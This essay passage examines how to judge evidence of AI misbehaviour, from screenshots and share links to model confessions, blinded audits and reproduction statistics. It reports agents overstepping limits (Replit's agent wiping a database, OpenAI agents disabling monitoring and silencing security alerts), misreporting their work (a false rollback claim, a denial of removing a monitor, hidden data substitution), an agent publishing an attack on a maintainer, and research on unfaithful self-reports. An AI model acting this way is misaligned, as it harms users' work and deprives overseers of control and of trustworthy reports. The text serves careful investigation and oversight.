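| Provider-side log | What the model received and returned, and which model it was | The provider | What the user did outside the product |

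The provider's log records the most, but the provider is a party to the dispute and outsiders rarely see the log. A user's best evidence is often two weaker records that different people control, because a forger would have to make both records match.

### Screenshots

Every major web browser has tools that let people change the text of a page on their own screen. Someone can replace a chatbot's answer with an invented one and take a screenshot, and the fonts and layout will be right because the rest of the page is real. A screenshot is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than the reporter's typed account. It commits the reporter to exact words, which others can compare with later evidence.

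People who report agent failures often have only a screenshot to post. Many coding agents run in a terminal window with no share button, so a picture of the terminal is the quickest way to show what happened.

### What a share link leaves out

A share link opens a copy of a chat on the provider's own website. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched posts on X for transcripts of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not want. They rated share links as highly reliable evidence because, unlike screenshots, the links "cannot be doctored or faked".

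A working shared link on the provider's real domain is very good evidence that the product gave the reply shown. The text comes from the provider's server, where the user has no ordinary way to rewrite it. A forger would have to break into the provider's systems or build a lookalike page. OpenAI tells readers in *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* to check that a link uses the chatgpt.com domain.

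A user can stage a genuine reply through ChatGPT's custom instructions, which are standing requests that apply to all of that user's chats. They can run to 5,000 characters on most paid plans, and people who open a shared link do not see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Suppose a user writes there, "If I ask why my tests failed, confess that OpenAI told you to break my code." The user then opens a new chat, asks why the tests failed and shares the link. If the model complies, readers see the authentic question and confession but not the instruction that produced the confession.

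Honest users can mislead people the same way. Someone who told the chatbot a year ago to be blunt and never apologise may have forgotten doing so by the time they post a link to a rude answer. Saved memories can have the same effect, and OpenAI does not list them among the contents of a conversation link. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognise that a strange reply may result from the user's prompting, and they told their automated classifier to mark such reports down. However, the classifier can't take an instruction into account if it is missing from the material it is given.

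Other omissions depend on the provider. A shared Claude chat shows the messages but not the files the user attached, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. It also hides the raw data that Claude fetched through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools). If Claude followed an instruction in an attached file, viewers may see the result but not the instruction. A link to a chat with a Gem (a customised version of Google's Gemini chatbot) shows the Gem's name, but the user decides whether to include its instructions, according to a Google help page copied in April 2026. Google and OpenAI let users share a single reply instead of the whole chat. None of the three companies lists the exact model version among the things a conversation link shows.

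Shared links can also change or disappear. On a personal ChatGPT account, the link shows a snapshot that the user can update, so two people who open it a week apart may read different things. The link stops working if the user deletes the conversation or the account. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default. A dead link is therefore only weak evidence that the reporter has something to hide, and anyone who expects a dispute should save a copy while the page is up. Employees often can't offer a public link, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict links made in company workspaces to members of the same organisation.

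Even a complete link shows only the chat the user chose to share. If a model gives a bad answer 5% of the time, a user who asks the same question in twenty fresh chats has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Someone who sees only a link to the worst chat can't tell how the model answered in the other nineteen.

A reporter who wants to convince sceptics can publish material from their data export as well as the shared link. OpenAI's export for personal accounts includes the user's custom instructions and a file that matches each shared link to its conversation. The user can edit the export, so it can't prove that the instructions were harmless. But if it matches the link wherever the two overlap, readers have to trust the reporter only for the parts that the link leaves out.

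### Session logs and code history

A coding harness usually writes its session log as plain text on the user's computer, where the user can change it. The log is still much better evidence than a chat transcript, because it describes actions that leave traces elsewhere. If it contains a command at 14:02 that deleted a database, the database host and the backup service may also have records of that command. The provider can look up the session ID. A forger would have to alter all of these records, including those held by other companies.

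A session log usually can't show what the model "knew" at a given moment, which was the problem with Kozloski's charge that Claude had lied. Showing that would require a log of the exact text the model received.

Code history has a protection that session logs usually lack. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes, gives each commit an identifier that it computes from the commit's contents and from the identifier of the commit before it:

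$$h_n = H(\text{files}_n, \text{author}_n, \text{date}_n, \text{message}_n, h_{n-1})$$

*H* is a hash function, which turns any amount of text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. Rewriting an old commit therefore changes the identifier of every later commit, and a colleague with an earlier copy will notice.

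This protects the order and content of the changes, but not the labels. The author's name and the date are whatever the committer's computer supplied. A harness can automatically add a line that credits a model as co-author, like the one in Keeper's exhibit, but a person could also type it. There is no particular reason to think anyone did so in Keeper's case, but a sceptic who wanted to check would need the session log that goes with the commit.

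Code hosts such as GitHub keep their own records of who posted what and when. These records are valuable because the host normally has no stake in the dispute, but they are incomplete. In a talk on GitHub forensics for the security conference Black Hat, McCarthy (2025) warned that GitHub does not log all events publicly, that outside archives of its data have gaps, and that both attackers and defenders often delete evidence.

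### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how much public records can prove when private ones are missing. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act for long periods without supervision.

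Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub data and published the files with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the posting, since a person would have needed to sleep, but it doesn't show whose idea the attack was. An agent ordered to retaliate would have left the same timestamps as one that chose to.

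Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward with the history of SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions. The owner came forward anonymously and released the file but not its history. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes Shambaugh's follow-up, which reprints the file in full. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, never stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

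If the file is genuine, it shows that an agent can end up publishing an attack on a named person even when its standing instructions are rude but fairly ordinary and don't call for one. That makes the case much more worrying than if the file had included the instruction "punish anyone who rejects your code".

The file doesn't establish the cause, partly because it may not be the version the agent was using that day. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instructions, and this one had permission to. The owner could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. The owner also claimed to have sent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and to have read the attack only after it was published. No log of those messages is public. The agent's blog had a nearly identical copy of the file, but the owner could post there too, so the two copies are not independent evidence.

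Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that its owner had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who scored this incident higher than any other in their collection, were less cautious. They wrote that the agent had operated outside its owner's intentions, but others know those intentions only from the owner's own account. Shambaugh's estimate fits the evidence better, although another careful person could reasonably choose different numbers.

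The records that might have settled the dispute are probably gone. The owner deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* quotes the agent's profile, which describes the deletion as "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The agent had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company ever had a full log.

### The LaMDA interview

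A transcript can mislead readers even if it reproduces the model's replies word for word. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and offered a long interview as evidence. At the end of the document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he explained how he and a colleague had put it together. They merged nine conversations from two days and reordered some exchanges. They rewrote some of their own questions and marked those as edited. They sometimes joined LaMDA's replies into a single answer where they had prompted it to "go on". According to Lemoine, they never changed LaMDA's wording.

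That promise protects readers less than it seems to, because a reply depends on the whole conversation before it. If an editor moves the reply or rewrites the question, readers see an answer to a question that nobody asked in that form. In one edited question, the interviewer suggests that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and LaMDA agrees. Readers can't tell whether the original question was more or less leading. Joining answers together also makes LaMDA look more forthcoming than it was.

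Lemoine was more open about his editing than most people who post transcripts. He linked to the raw conversations, gave the hours at which they would appear in Google's logs, and admitted that the interface had hidden which model was answering. But only people inside Google could use the links and logs. The short introduction to Lemoine's public version mentions the merged sessions and the edited questions but not the changed order. A wider audience learned of the changed order through a leaked copy and reports such as Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*.

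Even complete raw logs would not have settled whether LaMDA had feelings. They would have shown only that it produced sentences about having feelings, which both sides could accept. Google objected to Lemoine's conclusion, replying that the evidence did not support his claims, without disputing the quotations.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Excerpts matter most in disputes over serious harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, relying on his chat logs, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August that year. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from their side.

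OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and said that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them, because, it said, the material was sensitive. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

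The two sides' main statements about the chats don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can direct someone to help a hundred times and also encourage him in other messages. The hundred referrals don't negate the family's excerpts, if those are accurate, but if OpenAI's count is accurate, a reader who has seen only the complaint has an incomplete picture of how ChatGPT behaved. Interpreting the count also requires context, such as the total number of messages and whether the referrals came before, during or after the replies that the family objects to.

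Every complaint has to quote selectively, and OpenAI also chose which parts of the chats to cite publicly. A fair test for an excerpt is whether the omitted text changes the meaning of what remains. The full transcripts would let a judge or jury apply that test. They could also establish what ChatGPT wrote and in what order, but not, by themselves, why Adam Raine died. That depends on evidence about his life and health outside the chats, and on legal questions about what a company owes its users.

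No court appears to have ruled on those questions in his case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had granted a petition to coordinate it with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, and had put them on hold until a trial judge took over. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a round-up from November 2026, gives the family's allegations and OpenAI's denial but no verdict.

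### Signed outputs

Cryptography could remove some of these doubts. The simplest proposal is for the provider to attach a digital signature to everything its models produce. The provider signs with a key it keeps secret and publishes a matching key so that anyone can check the signature. For a conversation of *n* messages, it could work like this.

1. The provider's server adds a random number $r_i$ to each message $m_i$ and computes a fingerprint, $c_i = H(r_i, m_i)$. The system prompt, custom instructions and memories count as messages.
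2. The server makes a list of all the fingerprints, the model version and the time, and signs the list with the private key.
3. The user receives the signed list along with the conversation, and the random numbers for the messages that the user may see.
4. To publish the conversation, the user posts the list, the messages and their random numbers.
5. A reader recomputes each fingerprint, compares it with the list and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails.

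The separate fingerprints make selective quotation visible. A user who wants to keep message 13 private can omit its text but has to keep its fingerprint in the list, so readers know that something is missing. The user or the provider can later reveal the message to a judge, who can confirm that it is the original. The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing a short message such as "yes" and checking the guess by computing its fingerprint. The provider could keep its system prompt secret in the same way while committing itself to one version.

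Email already works roughly like this. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages to help filter spam, and outsiders have used those signatures to confirm that leaked emails were unaltered. This is also the best argument against signing chats, because people tell chatbots private things and a signature would let a thief prove that a stolen conversation was real. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in 2020 that Google should regularly publish its old email signing keys, so that anyone could forge an old message and the signature on a leaked one would prove nothing. A provider could do the same with chats after a few months, though reporters would then have to get their evidence checked before the keys came out. A simpler compromise would be to sign chats only when the user asks.

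Users can also get proof without the provider's help, by using a protocol called TLSNotary. Saved encrypted traffic from the website isn't enough, because a browser and a server share the same secret keys during a connection, so the user could have made up the saved data. TLSNotary splits the user's side of those keys between the user and a third party, the notary, so that neither can forge the server's messages alone. The notary can then vouch for what the server sent without reading it, but readers have to trust that the notary and the user did not collude.

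A provider's signature would protect users if the company denied what its product said, and would protect the company against forged complaints. It would do much less against a dishonest provider, which could sign a list that gave the wrong model version or left out an instruction. Secure hardware can help with the model version, since some chips can sign a fingerprint of the software they are running, but outsiders would still need to know what that software does. A signature on an answer weakened by the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 would have been valid but would not have revealed those limits.

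Signatures also cover only what the server handled. They can prove that a model issued a delete command, but not that the harness ran it. If Claude tells a user that it sabotaged the code, a signature proves that Claude said so, and the user still has to check whether it did.

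## What the model's own account is worth

Developers who think an AI system has damaged their work often ask it what happened, and it often confesses. The public learned of the best-known agent failure of 2025, at the software company Replit, largely through the agent's confession. A model's confession is weaker evidence than a person's, because people remember at least some of what they did and usually have reasons not to admit it, and neither is true of a language model in the same way.

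### How a model produces a confession

When a user types "Why did you sabotage my code?", the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation. In the human writing that models learn from, someone facing an angry accuser often apologises and gives a reason. Providers also train chatbots to be agreeable. The model is therefore likely to apologise and state a motive, whether or not it had one.

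A model can produce such an account without finding out what caused the earlier action. It could in principle have some access to the cause, since a model that rereads the same text recomputes much of the same internal activity. But the text has often changed by the time the user asks. The harness may have replaced the early part of a long session with a summary, and some products drop the model's earlier reasoning. A different model may also be answering. Users can check how much a confession depends on memory by pasting the log into another company's model and telling it that it wrote the code. If that model confesses just as fluently, the first model didn't need to remember the event to confess.

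Drew Breunig argued during the sabotage dispute of November 2026 that asking a model proves nothing, because it will usually apologise for whatever the user objects to. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), a talk he gave a month earlier, helps explain why by describing how text already in a session steers what the model writes next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the original *Pokémon Red*, several times concluded that it had to bring a guard some tea, which is true only in the 2004 remake. Once the tea was on its to-do list, the model spent hours looking for it. A false explanation can persist in the same way. If an agent's first apology includes the words "I panicked", those words become part of the input to every later answer, and ten more questions may produce ten more references to panic that don't confirm each other.

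Breunig also presented an experiment by Carolina Camassa and Derek Shiller on 13 models. They told each model to translate every question into Russian, but filled the chat history with up to 50 earlier turns answered in French. The history affected every model. The small model Gemma 3 12B followed the instruction less than half the time after a few French examples, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept following it after many more. A long session of accusations and apologies also fills the history with examples, and it probably makes another apology more likely.

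### Experiments on self-report

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering report what influenced their answers. They asked each model multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

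In another part of the study, they trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An earlier study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found only one mention of the bias in 426 explanations.

These models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. The results also concern omissions, so they don't show how often a model invents a cause. But the reasoning in these tests came before the answer and could have helped produce it. An explanation that a model gives an hour after deleting a file had no part in the deletion, so there is less reason to expect it to be accurate.

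Researchers have also looked inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is how people are taught to add but not the method the researchers had traced. Anthropic also found that the same model was inconsistent about its own abilities. It would "search" GitHub for some subjects and deny being able to search for others, although it had no internet access in either case.

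Later work found a limited ability to introspect. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but that is much better than guessing because the concept could have been almost anything. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

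Another of Lindsey's tests bears on confessions of intent. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal activity, which counts against the view that such answers come only from the visible text, but the test also shows that a model can be made to claim an intention it never had.

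The third group measures how easily models give in. In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a model admits fault 98% of the time when it has done nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio of its admission cannot be higher than

$$\frac{P(\text{admits}\mid \text{at fault})}{P(\text{admits}\mid \text{not at fault})} \le \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 1.02$$

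and the admission is almost worthless as evidence.

Models have become less pliable since then. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave in in 58% of cases, changing to a right answer in 44% and to a wrong one in 15% (figures rounded). A model that backs down may well be conceding a real mistake, but the concession alone doesn't show that it is. Both studies used questions with known answers. Nobody can look up the answer to "Did you do this on purpose?", so there is even less to stop a model from agreeing.

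Training can make admissions more informative. OpenAI researchers led by Manas Joglekar trained a version of GPT-5 to add a report after each answer, listing the instructions it had received and whether it had followed them (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a breach never lowered the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. These reports are better evidence than the usual confession because the model writes one after every answer, without a user's accusation to suggest what it should say. But the model can report only the breaches it recognises.

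### Replit's confession and OpenAI's denial

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was making an app with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to change nothing without permission, it wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission, "panicked" on seeing empty results, and destroyed months of work. It also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data.

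The confession contained a mixture of claims:

- The deletion was real. The records were missing, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.
- The lack of permission was also real, because Lemkin's instructions were in the chat.
- The statement about recovery was false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.
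- The panic is unverified. It would be a strange thing to find in a log, and the agent could have produced the word simply because people often use it to explain rash acts.

The false statement could have harmed Lemkin the most, because a user who trusted the agent for being frank about the deletion might have given up on data that was still there. The agent's claim that it panicked, which made a memorable headline, has the least evidence behind it.

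OpenAI disclosed the opposite case in October 2026. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra, assigned to move a program to a new setup, removed the program's monitoring so that the code would match a reference version. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor." CNA dates the removal to 6 October, while ABC Audio says it was discovered that day. On 3 October, another agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had instructions not to send messages while it searched a chat app's history, and it treated them as a reason to silence the alerts.

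As with Replit, the record of what the agent did settles the occurrence claim. Anyone with access to the code can check whether the monitor is missing, regardless of the agent's denial. It is harder to tell whether the denial was a lie, because a model can write a false summary by working from the task description without rereading the changes. That innocent explanation is somewhat weaker here than it was for Claude's assurances at Keeper, since ABC Audio reports that both of OpenAI's agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring. The subject had therefore come up before the denial, although it may no longer have been in the text the model received when it answered. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be a harmless excess of persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was building tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

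### Audits by a second model

In November 2026, several developers asked a rival model, usually Gemini 4 Neon, to inspect Claude's work. This avoids some of the problems with confessions, because the auditor reads the code itself and is not accused of anything. But it still responds to its instructions, such as Kozloski's request that Neon look for sabotage in Keeper's code.

An instruction like that makes false positives more likely in two ways. It implies there is something to find, so an empty report looks like a failure to do the job. It also gives the auditor a label for whatever turns up. Most large codebases contain redundant checks, odd defaults and slow loops, and an auditor looking for sabotage can describe any of them as sabotage. Human experts have the same weakness. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had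 declared a match years before. They told the examiners it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said the prints didn't match, and a fourth couldn't decide.

False positives matter so much because sabotage, if it happens, is probably rare. If two of the 400 changes in a codebase are sabotage, an auditor that catches both and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about ten flags, of which two are right. If a leading instruction raises the false-positive rate to 30%, the auditor will produce about 121 flags, and its report will look far more damning even though still only two flags are right.

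Astropulse, the pixel artist, also had Neon audit his other projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". An auditor that finds sabotage in every project may be right, but it would report the same thing if it mistook all code for sabotage. His other finding, that one of his programs ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes, is better evidence because someone else could time both versions. But it shows only that the changes slowed the program, which is common even when nobody intends harm.

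A developer can blind an audit without special equipment:

1. Remove the names of authors and models, including the lines that credit a model as co-author. Mix in changes by people and by other models.
2. Give the auditor each instruction with the resulting change, and ask whether the change does anything that the instruction didn't call for. Leave out words such as "sabotage".
3. Include code known to be clean, along with some faults planted on purpose.
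4. Run the audit with models from several providers, in separate sessions.
5. Have a person who doesn't know where the code came from check the flagged changes and a random sample of the rest.

Developers most often skip the test on clean code, but the other numbers are hard to interpret without it. In the audit by the developer Wappy, Neon flagged 34% of Claude's commits. That would be alarming if Neon had flagged only 3% of the commits people wrote before the project used AI, but it would be very weak evidence about Claude if Neon had flagged 31% of them. Planted faults measure the opposite error, since an auditor that misses them all can't show that anyone's code is sound. Using several auditors helps less than it seems, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and a model may also favour code that resembles its own.

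Known controls also make it possible to judge the auditor. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which a human working with an AI auditor caught three models that sabotaged work and did not flag two benign ones. The result is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

Even a well-blinded audit finds only departures from instructions, and only a pattern in them would suggest a purpose. Schirano's charge, for example, implies that Claude makes more frequent or more harmful unrequested changes in AI research code than in, say, accounting software. A blind audit of both kinds of code could test that.

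### Using an account as a lead

Breunig's conclusion is right about proof, but a model's account can still save an investigator a lot of time. An agent that has worked for two days may have made thousands of tool calls, and asking it where to look is quicker than reading them all. In a test of AI research agents that Anthropic published, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly substituted zeros for values that an experiment depended on, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when questioned directly. After that disclosure, anyone with the files could look for the zeros.

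It also helps to word questions specifically, such as "Which files did you change after 14:00, and with which commands?", because the answer can be checked against the log. Asking "Did you lie to me?" tends to encourage an apology instead. The questions are best asked in a fresh copy of the session, before any accusation, and after saving the log, since an agent with access to the computer may be able to change it.

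Police investigators face a similar problem with human confessions. They try to hold back details that only the culprit would know, but they often fail. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied forty people who had confessed to crimes and whom DNA tests later cleared. According to the police, all but two had supplied specific details of the crime, and Garrett concluded that the police had probably disclosed many of those details during questioning. Users also disclose details whenever they paste an error message into the chat and ask the agent to explain what it did wrong. If the agent instead names a file that nobody has mentioned, and the code history shows an unrequested change there, the user can report the change without relying on the confession.

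## What reproduction shows, and what failed reproduction shows

When a user reports a failure, other people often try to reproduce it. Sceptics may try within minutes of seeing a viral post and reply that the same prompt works fine for them, while a provider's engineers may spend days on it. How much these attempts show depends on what the tester tried to repeat, how many times they tried, and how closely they matched the original conditions.

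### Same words, same behaviour, same rate

If a tester gets the reported text back word for word, that is good evidence that the transcript is real, because the model would not happen to produce several paragraphs that someone had made up. Getting different text is almost no evidence that the transcript is fake, because the model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

Most disputes are about behaviour. If an agent deleted a folder that the user had told it to keep, the question is whether it will do so again, whatever it writes along the way. Reproducing the failure once shows that it is possible under the tester's conditions and makes the original report more believable. Repeats can also reveal the cause if the tester changes only one condition. Suppose a tester suspects that the agent deleted the folder because a line in the system prompt says to tidy up. The tester runs the task twenty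 times with the line and twenty times without it, and the agent deletes the folder in six runs, all with the line. If the line made no difference, all six deletions would occur in the runs with the line only about 1% of the time. Astropulse's two training runs differed in more than the choice of model, so they can't support this kind of argument.

Measuring a rate takes more work. The tester has to decide in advance how many trials to run and what will count as a failure, and choose tasks that resemble what customers do. Three deletions in 600 runs give an estimated rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The estimate also covers only those 600 tasks, and an agent tested on tidying temporary files may behave differently in a folder of family photographs.

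### Why a true report may not repeat

Random sampling is the most familiar reason that answers vary. Testers often try to remove it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely next fragment of text, but on most commercial services the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 to get 1,250. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

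The order varies because the server's workload varies. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a model's scores, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied fragments scores higher. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the lab found that this was not the cause. When it ran the same multiplication on the same data a thousand times, the results were identical.

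The lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 fragments, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so the chance that two of these runs matched in full was below 8%, even though the question was easy and temperature zero is supposed to remove randomness. When the lab used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This software was slower, and a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved version. A provider could offer a slow, repeatable mode for investigating complaints.

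More repeats or better arithmetic won't remove other obstacles to reproduction. A safeguard may have passed the original request to a different model. The reporter's user account may contain stored memories that the tester's lacks. After the original request, the provider may have changed the system prompt or the harness without renaming the product, or retired the model.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a failure that could no longer be reproduced. Asked about a correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, OpenAI's model GPT-3 had made up a series of explanations, including one about the prices of corn and krill. When asked the same question later, it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The title suggests that OpenAI had patched the answers. But the company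 had also switched its default models in January 2022 to versions trained on human feedback, which could have had the same effect. Repeating the original question can't distinguish these explanations, but asking about other meaningless correlations could, because a patch for one question would not improve the answers to others.

Old models are easier to test if somebody keeps a copy, which anyone can do with a downloadable model. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so its staff should be able to rerun an old case even when outsiders can't.

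Long agent sessions are the hardest to repeat, because the agent changes its surroundings as it works. A developer can restore last month's code, but not last month's web pages, database contents or replies from colleagues. Starting again from the beginning usually wastes time, so it is better to start just before the failure, giving the same model the exact text it had received at that point and letting it continue a hundred times. A failure that happens in one session in 10,000 may happen in 3% of runs from there, since the unusual circumstances that led to it are already in place. At that rate, a hundred runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

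This method would work for Keeper if the logs contain enough of the text. Kozloski or Anthropic could repeatedly restart the helper agent that classified ethnicity as a "protected trait" and count how often it does so again. They could then replace skin tone with hair length in the instructions and see whether the rule disappears.

### What a clean run of trials is worth

Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that *n* trials all miss it is

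$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

Take an agent that acts without permission in one session in 200, roughly the rate suggested by Anthropic's figures for Fable 5. A tester who runs 100 sessions has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a reader had thought it equally likely that the agent does this in one session in 200 and that it never does, 100 clean sessions should bring the first possibility down only to

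$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+1} \approx 38\%$$

A reader who began at 50 to 1 in favour of the report, perhaps because the user had posted a session log, would still be at 30 to 1.

| True rate | Chance that 100 trials all miss | Even odds fall to | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 38% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 48% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | just under 50% | 29,956 |

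A hundred trials without a failure are therefore strong evidence that the failure isn't common, but almost no evidence that it isn't a rare one. Few users could pay for 598 runs of a long agent task.

The same formula gives a limit on the rate when the tester sees no failures at all. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately

$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. After 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%, which for a product with ten million sessions a day would still allow 300,000 failures daily. "We could not reproduce this in 100 attempts" is a perfectly honest statement, but it comes nowhere near showing that the failure is rare.

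These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that *p* is the same in all of them as it was for the person who complained. The second assumption fails more often. A hundred runs from a fresh account all lack the reporter's memories, and if the memories caused the failure, the tester has in effect made one failed attempt a hundred times. If *c* is the chance that the tester recreated the conditions that mattered, and the failure can't occur without them, then

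$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1-c) + c\,(1-p)^n$$

If *c* is one half, this never falls below 50%, however many trials the tester runs, and a probability that starts at even odds never falls below one in three. After enough trials, asking the reporter for their settings is more useful than running more.

### The quarrel over GPT-3's mistakes

A tester can also make the opposite error and treat a result that took many attempts as typical. Both errors appeared in a 2020 argument about GPT-3. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review that the model had no idea what it was talking about. One of their prompts described a thirsty person who has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink the mixture and added, "You are now dead."

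A month earlier, the writer Gwern (2020) had written, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," which applies directly to their tests. He wrote that the overwhelming majority of the failures he met went away once he found a better prompt or settings, and he concluded that he had been at fault.

Gwern is right that a wrong answer to one prompt can't show that a model lacks the knowledge, since another prompt may get a right answer. But a right answer after a long search can be luck. Someone who tries fifty prompts five times each, looking for an answer that comes up in 1% of draws, has a 92% chance of getting it at least once. To rule out luck, they would have to run the winning prompt again on new questions. They also need to know the right answer to recognise it, and people with a real question usually don't. Gwern's maxim is about what GPT-3 could do with expert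 prompting, while most users would care more about what it did when they typed an ordinary sentence.

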